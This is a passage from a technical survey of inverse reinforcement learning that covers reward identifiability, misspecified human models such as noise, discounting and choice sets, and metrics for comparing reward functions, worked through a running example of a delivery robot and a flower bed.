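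Skalse and colleagues prove that such errors have no limit. Whenever an action in a given state has different outcome probabilities in the new environment than in the original, a reward can fit the original demonstrations perfectly and still give that action any expected value in the new environment.

This proof requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible, but shaping can still cause harm. Suppose the halfway square on the path in yard one has a potential of 3. The shaped reward is −1 + 3 = 2 for driving forward from the square before it, and −1 − 3 = −4 for driving off it. The added and subtracted 3s cancel, so the owner's walks fit this reward as well as they fit the true one. If someone then shuts a gate between the halfway square and the one before it, the robot drives into the gate, stays where it is,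 and collects 2 on every attempt.

Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers bonuses that depend on the square the robot actually reaches. The bonus here is attached to the action and is calculated as if the gate were open.

### Demonstrations from several environments

One remedy is to watch people with the same reward act in different environments. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, if their transitions or discount factors differ in a suitable way. Each environment has its own set of free numbers v, but the formula must give the same reward in both, which rules out most combinations of these numbers.

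Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. With n states, two environments have 2n unknown values, linked by linear equations. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, leaving one degree of freedom. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states, the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. On a grid of 100 squares, changing the share of moves that went in a random direction from 20% to 40% was enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Changing only the discount factor also worked.

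The test always fails when part of the state changes independently of everything the person does. If the owner enjoys sunny days, watching their walks won't reveal it, because sunshine adds the same amount to every policy's return. Watching more people in more environments doesn't help. But a robot that can't control the weather doesn't need to know whether the owner likes sunshine, and Rolland and colleagues show that a reward can transfer to a new environment without being identified. This happens if and only if watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid world with random winds, experts in four environments were enough to plan optimally for any other pattern of wind.

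Knowing the reward's features in advance also helps. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the two environments tested were not enough to determine the reward. The same approach determined it exactly once the reward was assumed to be a weighted sum of three known features.

These results assume that we know each expert's policy perfectly. With a finite number of demonstrations, we can find only rewards that fit approximately. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that such a reward can produce the wrong behaviour in a new environment. Its example amounts to a person who wants to be in room 1 rather than room 0. In one environment the person's actions have no effect on which room comes next, and in another they have a tiny effect. The opposite reward, which favours room 0, fits the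 person's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. The two environments pass the rank test however tiny the effect is. But in a third environment, where actions control the room, a robot with the opposite reward keeps leaving room 1.

They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure how closely the undetectable changes in one environment match those in the other. If the two environments are different enough by this measure, a reward that fits both closely will transfer to any transition rule with a small loss. With only one environment, their guarantee covers only small changes to the transition rule.

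### Choosing where to demonstrate

An engineer who can choose the environments needs fewer demonstrations. Suppose we know only that c is between 2 and 20. A yard with a 6-step path would be useless, because the owner takes that path whenever c is above 1. If the path is 26 steps long, the owner takes it only when c is above 11. An owner with c = 5 crosses the bed instead, which narrows the range to between 2 and 11. The next yard can halve the range again.

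Villin and colleagues do something similar for many unknown weights and an expert who sometimes makes mistakes. After an initial pass through the available environments, they request each new demonstration in the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most strongly on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the worst loss across the available environments then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of the initial pass. In an environment outside the set, some error may remain however many demonstrations they collect within it.

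The researchers tested this on small random environments with simulated experts. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The environments in the "evenly varied" training sets all differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the "unevenly varied" sets some were near-duplicates and others were unusual.

| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
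|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Initial pass, then active choice | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Cycling through all environments | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

IRL from a single environment did worse than copying the expert, because the reward was too poorly determined to transfer better than a policy. Better transfer is the usual argument for inferring a reward.

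Active choice helped most when the environments varied unevenly. In another test with 100 mazes, it needed 20 demonstrations to match cycling's results with 100. It often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that none of the reachable squares is better than the others. The initial pass, which the proofs require, slowed learning in both tests. The simulated experts also matched the human model exactly, so the tests don't show how well the method works with people.

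### Keeping every reward that fits

An engineer who can't get more informative demonstrations can report all the rewards that fit the existing ones, known as the feasible reward set. In the three yards, with everything else fixed, this is the range from 4 to 6. If the same route is best under every reward in the set, the robot can take it safely. Otherwise, the engineer knows what is still in doubt.

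*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends this to demonstrators who all make mistakes. The method requires an upper limit on each demonstrator's regret. Each limit rules out some rewards, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all the limits.

If we know a limit on how much return a demonstration loses, bad demonstrations can supply information that good ones lack. Suppose the owner's walk along the path in yard one is within 1 of the best possible return. Crossing the bed can then return at most 1 more than taking the path, so (6 − 2c) − 2 ≤ 1 and c is at least 1.5. Suppose also that a careless neighbour crosses the bed, and we know that this loses at most 8. Then 2 − (6 − 2c) ≤ 8, so c is at most 6. Perfect walks through yard one could not give us this upper limit, however many we saw.

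We can trust the range for c only if the limits are true. If we had wrongly assumed that the neighbour lost at most 4, we would have concluded that c was at most 4 and excluded its true value of 5.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator has a low enough limit on regret and spends enough time on states and actions that no earlier demonstrator tried. They also bound how badly the best policy could score under any reward left in the set. One bound is small when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best behaviour. The other doesn't require a good demonstrator, but at least one demonstrator's regret limit must be tight enough to exclude each seriously wrong reward. Constant rewards always stay in the set because no behaviour has any regret under them, so the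 engineer still needs a way to choose among the remaining rewards.

### Choosing one reward from the set

Suppose we have seen the owner only in yard one, so c is above 2, and the robot now has to act in yard three. Many IRL methods return one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* calls these "best-case" methods, because they work well only if that reward happens to be close to the true one.

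A more cautious rule minimises the worst possible loss. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops this approach and gives an algorithm for judging which of two policies a person would prefer. In yard three, we need a cap on c, because otherwise the possible loss from crossing the bed has no limit. With a cap of 20, taking the path could lose at most 8 (if c is 2) and crossing the bed could lose at most 28 (if c is 20), so the robot takes the path. With a cap of 8, crossing the bed could lose at most 4, so the robot crosses it.

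The centroid paper averages over the set instead. Returns are linear in the reward, so the policy with the best average return is the optimal policy for the average reward, or centroid. If c is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 20, the average is 11 and the robot takes the path. With a cap of 8 instead of 20, the average is 5 and the robot crosses the bed, which is what the owner, whose c is 5, would want. Under both rules, the robot's choice depends on the cap, which the demonstrations don't determine.

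Treating all rewards as equally likely can also favour some behaviours over others. If we assume c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, then before watching any walks we already give the owner a 90% chance of taking the path in yard one. The paper proposes priors that make every policy equally likely to be demonstrated and derives formulas for the resulting centroids. This removes an arbitrary bias but doesn't provide the missing information about c.

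Another way to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour is to prefer simple ones. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that change over time, such as those of an owner who protects the flowers only in summer. To find the reward with the fewest changes, their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record for as long as one fixed reward can explain the behaviour, then begins a new period. They prove that this finds the minimum number of changes in a reasonable amount of computing time. They also look for rewards built from as few features as possible, a harder problem that they solve approximately. The explanations from both methods are correct only if the person's reward really is simple.

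### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

Even a known reward may not be enough to predict what an agent will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an observer can see an agent's decisions and how well they turn out by the agent's own measure. They also assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment. The observer can't see the agent's model of why those effects occur.

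Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to keep patients healthy. The hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to a particular level. In the training data, 40% of patients had that level naturally. All of them did well on treatment 1 and half did well on treatment 0, so measured over all patients, treatment 1 has an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

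Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond if their blood pressure were changed. The AI might expect treatment 1 to help all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse. Its overall estimate of treatment 1's advantage could be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so we can't tell which treatment it would choose. In this example, we could rule out treatment 0 only if the known advantage (0.2) were larger than the share of patients whose response is unknown (0.6).

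Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range, much as it does for rewards. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour can't rule out any decision if the agent learns only that something about the environment has changed and the observer doesn't know how the agent will interpret this.

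## When the demonstrator does not act as the model assumes

The limits described so far apply even when the model of the human is exactly right. A wrong model adds further errors, which are hard to notice because the wrong reward may fit the demonstrations as well as the right one does.

### A wrong β in the three yards

The owner takes the path in yard one 9 times in 10, so β(2c − 4) = 2.197. This equation gave c = 5 only because β was already known to be 0.366 from the owner's choices between two paths without flowers. Suppose an engineer never saw those choices and has to guess β.

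| Assumed β | Fitted c | Yard one | Yard two | Yard three | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.5 | path | path | path | 2 in yard three |
| 0.366 | 5.0 | path | path | bed | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | path | path | bed | 0 |
| 1 | 3.1 | path | bed | bed | 2 in yard two |

All four fit the walks in yard one equally well. Guessing 0.5 does no harm, since any β between about 0.27 and 0.55 puts c between 4 and 6, where the robot chooses correctly in all three yards. Guessing 1 overestimates how reliably the owner chooses. If a very reliable person still crosses the bed one time in ten, they can't mind it much, so c drops to 3.1. The robot needs a c above 4 to choose correctly in yard two, so it crosses the flowers there.

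The problem comes from guessing β while fixing the step penalty at 1. If the engineer instead infers both penalties using β = 1, the choices between paths without flowers give a step penalty of ln 3 / 3 = 0.366, and yard one then gives c = 1.83. A flower-bed square is still five times as bad as a step, so the robot chooses correctly in every yard.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Many human mistakes are systematic, but Boltzmann rationality treats them as random, with mistakes that lose more reward being rarer. In an essay on using IRL to learn human values, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. If the model assumes that this person knew the opening hours, they seem to have wanted a walk. Similarly, a person who keeps forgetting passwords may seem to want to reset them. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe that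 it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different reward.

Their most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Doing the work subtracts 1 from her total reward, finishing adds R, and each day of delay subtracts a tiny amount. A rational person would do the work on the first day or never. Alice cares about the paper but leaves it until the last day.

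Hyperbolic discounting can explain why someone plans to work and then puts it off. Suppose Alice divides the effort of future work by 1 plus the number of days until she has to do it. If work counts as 1 today, it counts as only ½ tomorrow, so she waits. Work on day 7 counts as 1/8 and work on day 8 as 1/9. The difference is so small that she may plan to start on day 7, then change her mind when the day arrives.

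Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to Alice's choices. One assumed that she acted optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, this model gave high confidence that she cared less about the paper than about avoiding the work. When she finally did the work, the model could fit the whole sequence only by assuming a lot of noise, and the estimate of R returned almost to where it had started. The other model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never gave high confidence that she didn't care.

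Long-term plans are also easy to misread. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could do better, but small errors about how the work leads to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99%. An algorithm that selects models only for predictive accuracy would then favour the wrong explanation. The data may also leave out the goal, as when a website's logs cover months of reading course notes but not the exam at the end.

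An owner who gives later steps less weight would also mislead the robot in yard three. Suppose the owner chooses as if γ were 0.8 and so takes the path, as the robot with that discount factor did. A robot that assumes no discounting infers that c is above 6, although it is 5, and takes the 16-step path too. If the owner would, on reflection, give every step equal weight, the robot's choice loses them 2 units of reward.

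### Can behaviour show which actions are mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate a person's biases from what they want. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all biases and limitations. A planner p and a reward R explain a policy π if p(R) = π. One possible planner produces π whatever the reward is, so every reward can explain π, and even observing the person in every possible situation would not rule any out.

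The usual response is to choose the simplest explanation, following Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, three absurd explanations are very simple.

| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy regardless of reward | 0 everywhere | The owner wants nothing |
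| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the owner does, 0 for anything else | The owner never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the owner does, 0 for anything else | The owner gets everything wrong |

A program for the true planner and reward can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward, so the policy can't be much more complex than the true explanation. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to a program for the policy, so it is about as short as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that a realistic explanation is longer because it has to specify each bias in detail. For example, anchoring makes people pay more or less for something after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

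Preferring simpler explanations doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite either. If R explains the owner's behaviour, so does −R with a planner that flips the sign of its reward and then plans as the original did. This adds only two minus signs to the program. Under this explanation, the owner loves crushed flowers, hates deliveries and always picks the worst route. A robot that maximised −R would circle on the flower bed forever, collecting a reward of 6 at every step.

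The proof relies on a reasonable choice of programming language, since in a contrived one the true explanation could be the shortest. But penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't fix the method, and neither does more data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that no observation can change the relative odds of two theories with identical predictions. This hardly matters to someone who only wants predictions, but a robot acts on the reward, and R and −R lead to opposite behaviour.

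### Assumptions that would help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want and how rational they are that it can't learn by observing them. Their theorem doesn't show that these assumptions have to be strong.

One weak assumption is that people do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the zero reward and the reversed one. It is a safe assumption for a familiar task like walking to a door, but less safe for a task that people find difficult. A second assumption is that the reward depends on outcomes, such as steps taken and flowers crushed. This rules out a reward of 1 for whatever the owner does. It is reasonable for deliveries, though people sometimes care about how they do something as well as the result.

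These two assumptions rule out the absurd explanations but don't determine which realistic one is correct. An owner with c = 5 who discounts too heavily can still look like a patient owner with c above 6. To tell them apart, an engineer could measure the owner's biases on tasks where the reward is known, then assume the same biases when interpreting the owner's behavior on other tasks. This works only if the owner makes the same kinds of mistakes in both. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that it was difficult without prior knowledge.

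An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls a bet. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that she is probably behind. The two rewards are exact opposites, and calling fits both. Her reasoning would show which one she has, because she relies on the cards in the first case and on her opponent's manner in the second. But the observer would have to know what each part of her reasoning refers to, which is hard to establish from brain activity.

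### Which wrong models are safe

Any usable model of human behavior will be wrong to some extent, so it helps to know which errors matter. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) consider a person who acts according to one model while the algorithm assumes another. They judge the inferred reward by whether it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

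| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | none | none |
| Boltzmann rationality | any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | a limited class | a wrong weight on randomness |

Boltzmann rationality is robust to some departures from its assumptions. If someone takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, the model still leads to a reward with the right optimal policies. These guarantees apply only to the environment where the person acted. For example, the robot that assumed β = 1 behaved correctly in yard one but went wrong in yard two.

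None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition rule. Suppose an algorithm assumes γ = 0.9, but the person doesn't discount. Adding −90 for entering a certain square and +100 for leaving it doesn't change the fit, because −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the algorithm can't determine whether these terms belong in the reward. Without discounting, they add 10 on every visit, enough to make a robot return to that square again and again. A wrong transition rule causes a similar problem, because terms that average zero under the assumed probabilities may not do so under the real ones.

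Skalse and Abate prove that assuming the wrong discount factor can lead to the wrong reward, for a broad class of models in almost any environment where actions affect what happens next. Their test is pass or fail, so assuming 0.98 instead of 0.99 fails just as assuming 0.5 does, even if the inferred reward is nearly right.

### When a small modelling error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one. They begin with a pessimistic theorem about tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any human model, there is another model that is arbitrarily close to it in every situation but leads to a very different inferred reward. The squared distance between the two rewards is more than half the largest possible.

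The proof changes the person's behaviour only at or very near the recorded actions. In one example, a person with an extreme reward is a billion times more likely to choose an action within a tiny interval around the recorded one than the assumed model predicts. The interval can be so narrow that the overall change in behaviour is negligible, yet the recorded action becomes strong evidence for the extreme reward. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and no ordinary bias would match so closely the actions that happened to be recorded.

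They then give a condition that excludes such cases. As a reward parameter increases, the logarithm of each action's probability must follow a curve that bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount k. An action that has started to become less likely can then never become more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding won't make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

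average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/k) × average KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the assumed probabilities of a person's actions are from the real ones, and is zero when they match. A more accurate human model reduces this divergence, which lowers the upper limit on the error in the inferred reward.

The limit can be loose. In yard one, if the engineer assumes β = 1 when it is really 0.366, the formula allows an error in c of up to 7.5 between c = 3.1 and c = 5, while the actual error is 1.9. An owner with β = 1 and c = 5 would almost never cross the bed, so the curve is nearly flat there and k is tiny. The paper's results for particular biases are also loose. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, they guarantee only that the KL divergence is at most 500, which is far too large to be informative.

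Experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging. They simulated people who overestimated their control over random events, were short-sighted, or were still learning the task. In small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward.

They also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated this policy as the true model of human play. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the true model, the error in the inferred reward shrank. This was an easy test, because the only unknown was the position of the landing pad and every intermediate model was a mixture of near-optimal play and the true model. A researcher's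 improved model of a person could introduce errors that the earlier model did not have.

The paper assumes that only one reward fits the data, so it also doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate. This assumption rules out the hidden bonuses of −90 and +100. The paper's optimistic conclusion therefore applies best to rewards with a few well-chosen features. Even then, a small error in the parameters can cause a large loss in an environment that magnifies the error.

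### Options the person did not have

A robot may also be wrong about what a person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye. The shopper never notices the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

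Some errors of this kind hardly matter. If the robot wrongly assumes that the owner in yard one also considered wandering around the lawn for 16 steps, the estimate of c falls only from 5 to 4.9, with β at 0.366. But if a locked gate had closed the path without the robot knowing, the owner would cross the bed on every walk, and the estimate would fall to the lowest value the engineer allows.

Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of error with simulated people in four grid worlds containing lava. The median loss was zero for every kind, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change its behaviour. They also proved that the average loss is exactly zero if a person would choose the same option from set X as from set Y, and the robot is as likely to mistake X for Y as Y for X. Compared with knowing the right set, the loss from one mistake equals the gain from the other.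 A wrong assumption can produce a gain by making the robot more confident in a belief that happens to be true.

The worst results came when the robot wrongly thought the best option was available to the person, and the person's real set of options and the set the robot assumed each contained options missing from the other. The person's choice could then look like the worst one possible, which led the robot towards the opposite of the true reward. The loss could be ten times the largest loss from the two kinds of error that differed from this one in only one respect.

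In a further experiment, the simulated person made a more natural mistake. They considered only routes that ended at a square marked as the goal, although they could have avoided the lava by stopping elsewhere. The robot treated the person's walk through the lava as a free choice and inferred a badly wrong reward.

### Learning from someone who is still learning

People often demonstrate a task before they have mastered it. Suppose the owner is new to yard one and crosses the bed on 5 of the first 10 walks, then takes the path 9 times in 10. With β at 0.366, the estimate of c rises from 2 after 10 walks to 4.5 after 100, because the early mistakes matter less as data accumulate.

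In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out when this kind of recovery is certain for two types of learner. A no-regret learner is a person who may learn in any way, as long as their average loss per step shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using estimates that converge to the true values. In both cases, an observer sees the person's actions but not their rewards.

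| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best behaviour | possible | open |
| The choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational person | impossible | open |
| The values of all actions | impossible | possible |

If the person is a no-regret learner, the observer can assume that their latest action in each situation is the best one. The observer's total loss is then at most the learner's total loss plus the number of situations. In general, the observer cannot learn more than which action is best, because a person who has settled on that action, like the perfectly rational owner, no longer reveals how the other actions compare.

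A Boltzmann learner keeps making informative mistakes. The observer can infer the values by treating the overall action frequencies as if they came from a fully trained person, as in the example with 100 walks. For the open cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that the total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. When there is only one situation, weaker guarantees already follow, because an observer who knows the values accurately also knows the best action.

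This strategy uses a known β, so it has the same problem described at the start of this section. The guarantees also apply in the long run, but a household robot may see only the clumsy early walks.

### Foresight that varies with the situation

Standard IRL assumes that people take the whole future into account. RHIP, the Google Maps algorithm, limits detailed planning to a fixed number of steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets that number change from moment to moment. The method extends AIRL by training several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. A separate network estimates how much weight to give each policy in the current state.

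The study used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The table shows how often the action each method predicted as most likely matched what the participant did in episodes held back from training.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
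| Foresight varying with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary clearly improved the predictions, though behavioural cloning predicted people better without inferring any reward. The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. The new method's rewards had a correlation with standard AIRL's of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, while training the same method twice gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 for crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 for overtaking. Most of the improvement seems to come from a better account of how people plan, and the experiment doesn't show that the new reward is closer to what they want.

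### Recovering beliefs as well as wants

Economists have long inferred preferences from sequences of decisions, in a field called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this field with IRL. Both fields usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the effects of their actions match the real probabilities. Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions make the same assumption implicitly.

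Dropping this assumption adds many unknowns. With 20 states and 5 actions, a person's beliefs about what each action leads to consist of 2,000 probabilities, while their policy has only 80 independent numbers. When a rational owner crosses the bed in yard one, that single choice can't reveal both their c and their belief about the length of the path. If the owner knows that the path takes 8 steps, c must be below 2. If c is 5, the owner must believe that the path takes more than 14 steps.

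Economists can recover beliefs when they already know the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants to win the game and set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The direction of each serve was then evidence of how the server thought it would affect the chance of winning. The researchers attribute the servers' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs. The method is convincing here because hardly anyone would dispute the reward. However, the researchers still had to restrict the form the beliefs could take, and few household tasks have such an obvious score.

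### Signs of a wrong human model

Predictions for new situations can expose a wrong model. The table gives the share of walks on which each of the four fits to yard one predicts the owner will take the path.

| Assumed β | Fitted c | Yard one | Yard two | Yard three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| 0.366 | 5.0 | 90% | 68% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 90% | 55% | 14% |
| 1 | 3.1 | 90% | 14% | 0.3% |

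The real owner takes the path on 68% of walks in yard two, so a few dozen walks there would show that a β of 1 is wrong. If no value of β fits all three yards, the model is wrong in some other way, and the pattern of its errors may help identify the problem. If the errors fade over successive visits, the person may be learning. If they grow with the length of a route or the time until a deadline, the person may be discounting unevenly or planning only a few steps ahead. If someone never takes an option that the model rates highly, they may not know about it or may be unable to take it. The clearest sign that the model is wrong is a choice it treats as impossible, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then switch to a safe default policy.

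A good fit in one environment is weak evidence that the model is right, since many wrong rewards fit equally well. Economists have a more demanding test, in which they estimate a model from the control group of a field experiment and check whether it predicts how the treatment group behaves. Rawat and Rust cite studies in which the model predicted this correctly.

An engineer can also fit the same data under several human models and see whether the reward changes. The comparison needs a baseline, because training the same method twice can give somewhat different rewards, as it did for Kim and colleagues. A different reward matters only if it changes the robot's decisions. In the yards, c ranges from 3.1 to 7.5 depending on the assumed β, but all four robots take the path if it is at most 10 steps long and cross the bed if it is at least 20. For paths in between, the engineer needs to measure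 β before relying on the robot's choice.

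## Checking a reward and correcting it with more human input

Four values of c, from 3.1 to 7.5, fitted the owner's walks in yard one. More walks there would not have distinguished between them, so the engineer needs another kind of input from the owner. A ranking is a good start because the engineer can compare it with the reward's ranking before training anything.

### Comparing rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the agreement with a number they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a record of everything an agent did in one run. A person ranks several trajectories, the engineer works out the return of each, and the two rankings then agree or disagree about every pair. The coefficient is

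(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and Q the number in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and Y those that only the person ties. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The car earned 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. People can also rank a mixture of outcomes, such as crashing on one trip in ten.

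| Behaviour | Return | Reward's rank | Person's likely rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arrives | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes on one trip in ten | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Always crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the reward had tied the two middle rows, the coefficient would have been 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91. The coefficient only counts pairs, so it gives a reward that tolerates crashes the same score as one that reverses two nearly equal routes. An engineer should therefore look at which pairs disagree.

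The score also depends on which trajectories the owner compares. In yard one, the faulty reward with c = 3 ranks the path, the bed and a 16-step wander exactly as the owner does, so it scores 1. The fault shows up only when the owner also compares the path and the bed in yard two. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied behaviour from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the food-and-water world where Booth and colleagues had watched experts fail, scores based on 12 such trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200.

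In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners had to choose the better of two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, and a real expert would have needed time to produce one.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to choose all eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had served as the expert by comparing 148 pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the rewards of the six practitioners who saw the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were about 20 percentage points,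 so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average. The researchers therefore also trained reward models to maximise an approximation of the coefficient. For each pair, they replaced the verdict of "agree" or "disagree" with tanh(α × difference in return), which changes smoothly, so an optimiser can follow its gradient. A single wrong label does limited damage because the loss from one pair can't exceed 2, whereas under the usual loss for learning from preferences it can grow without limit.

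### Distances between reward functions

Sometimes an engineer has a second reward function to compare with, such as the true reward in a simulated test. Scaling and potential shaping change a reward function's numbers without changing the best behaviour, so subtracting one function from the other doesn't help. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes the effects of both before comparing the functions.

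The first step replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. Suppose shaping has raised the potential of s by 3. That lowers R(s, a, s′) by 3, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s by 3, and the formula subtracts that average. The two changes cancel. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

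D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Training a policy on each reward and comparing the results can miss differences that matter later. If a person prefers A to B to C but the agent has learned the order A, C, B, it behaves perfectly until A becomes unreachable, and then it picks C over B. In one of Gleave's grid worlds, two rewards lead to the same route past a cliff when the agent never slips, but on slippery ground one of them leads to a longer, safer route. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

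A small distance also limits regret. If R is the true reward, the regret of the best policy for the other reward is at most

16K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is large if either reward's best policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. With K = 10 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier in front of ‖R‖ and D is 16,000, so only a tiny distance guarantees much.

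EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it can evaluate the reward on an impossible move, such as a robot jumping from the gate to the door in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes this because a learned reward is not trained on such moves and may return inaccurate values for them.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the transition rule to avoid some of EPIC's problems. Their family of measures removes redistribution over next states as well as shaping, then rescales both rewards and takes the distance between them. One way to do the first step is to pick any policy π, work out its values V under R, and replace the reward for each action with

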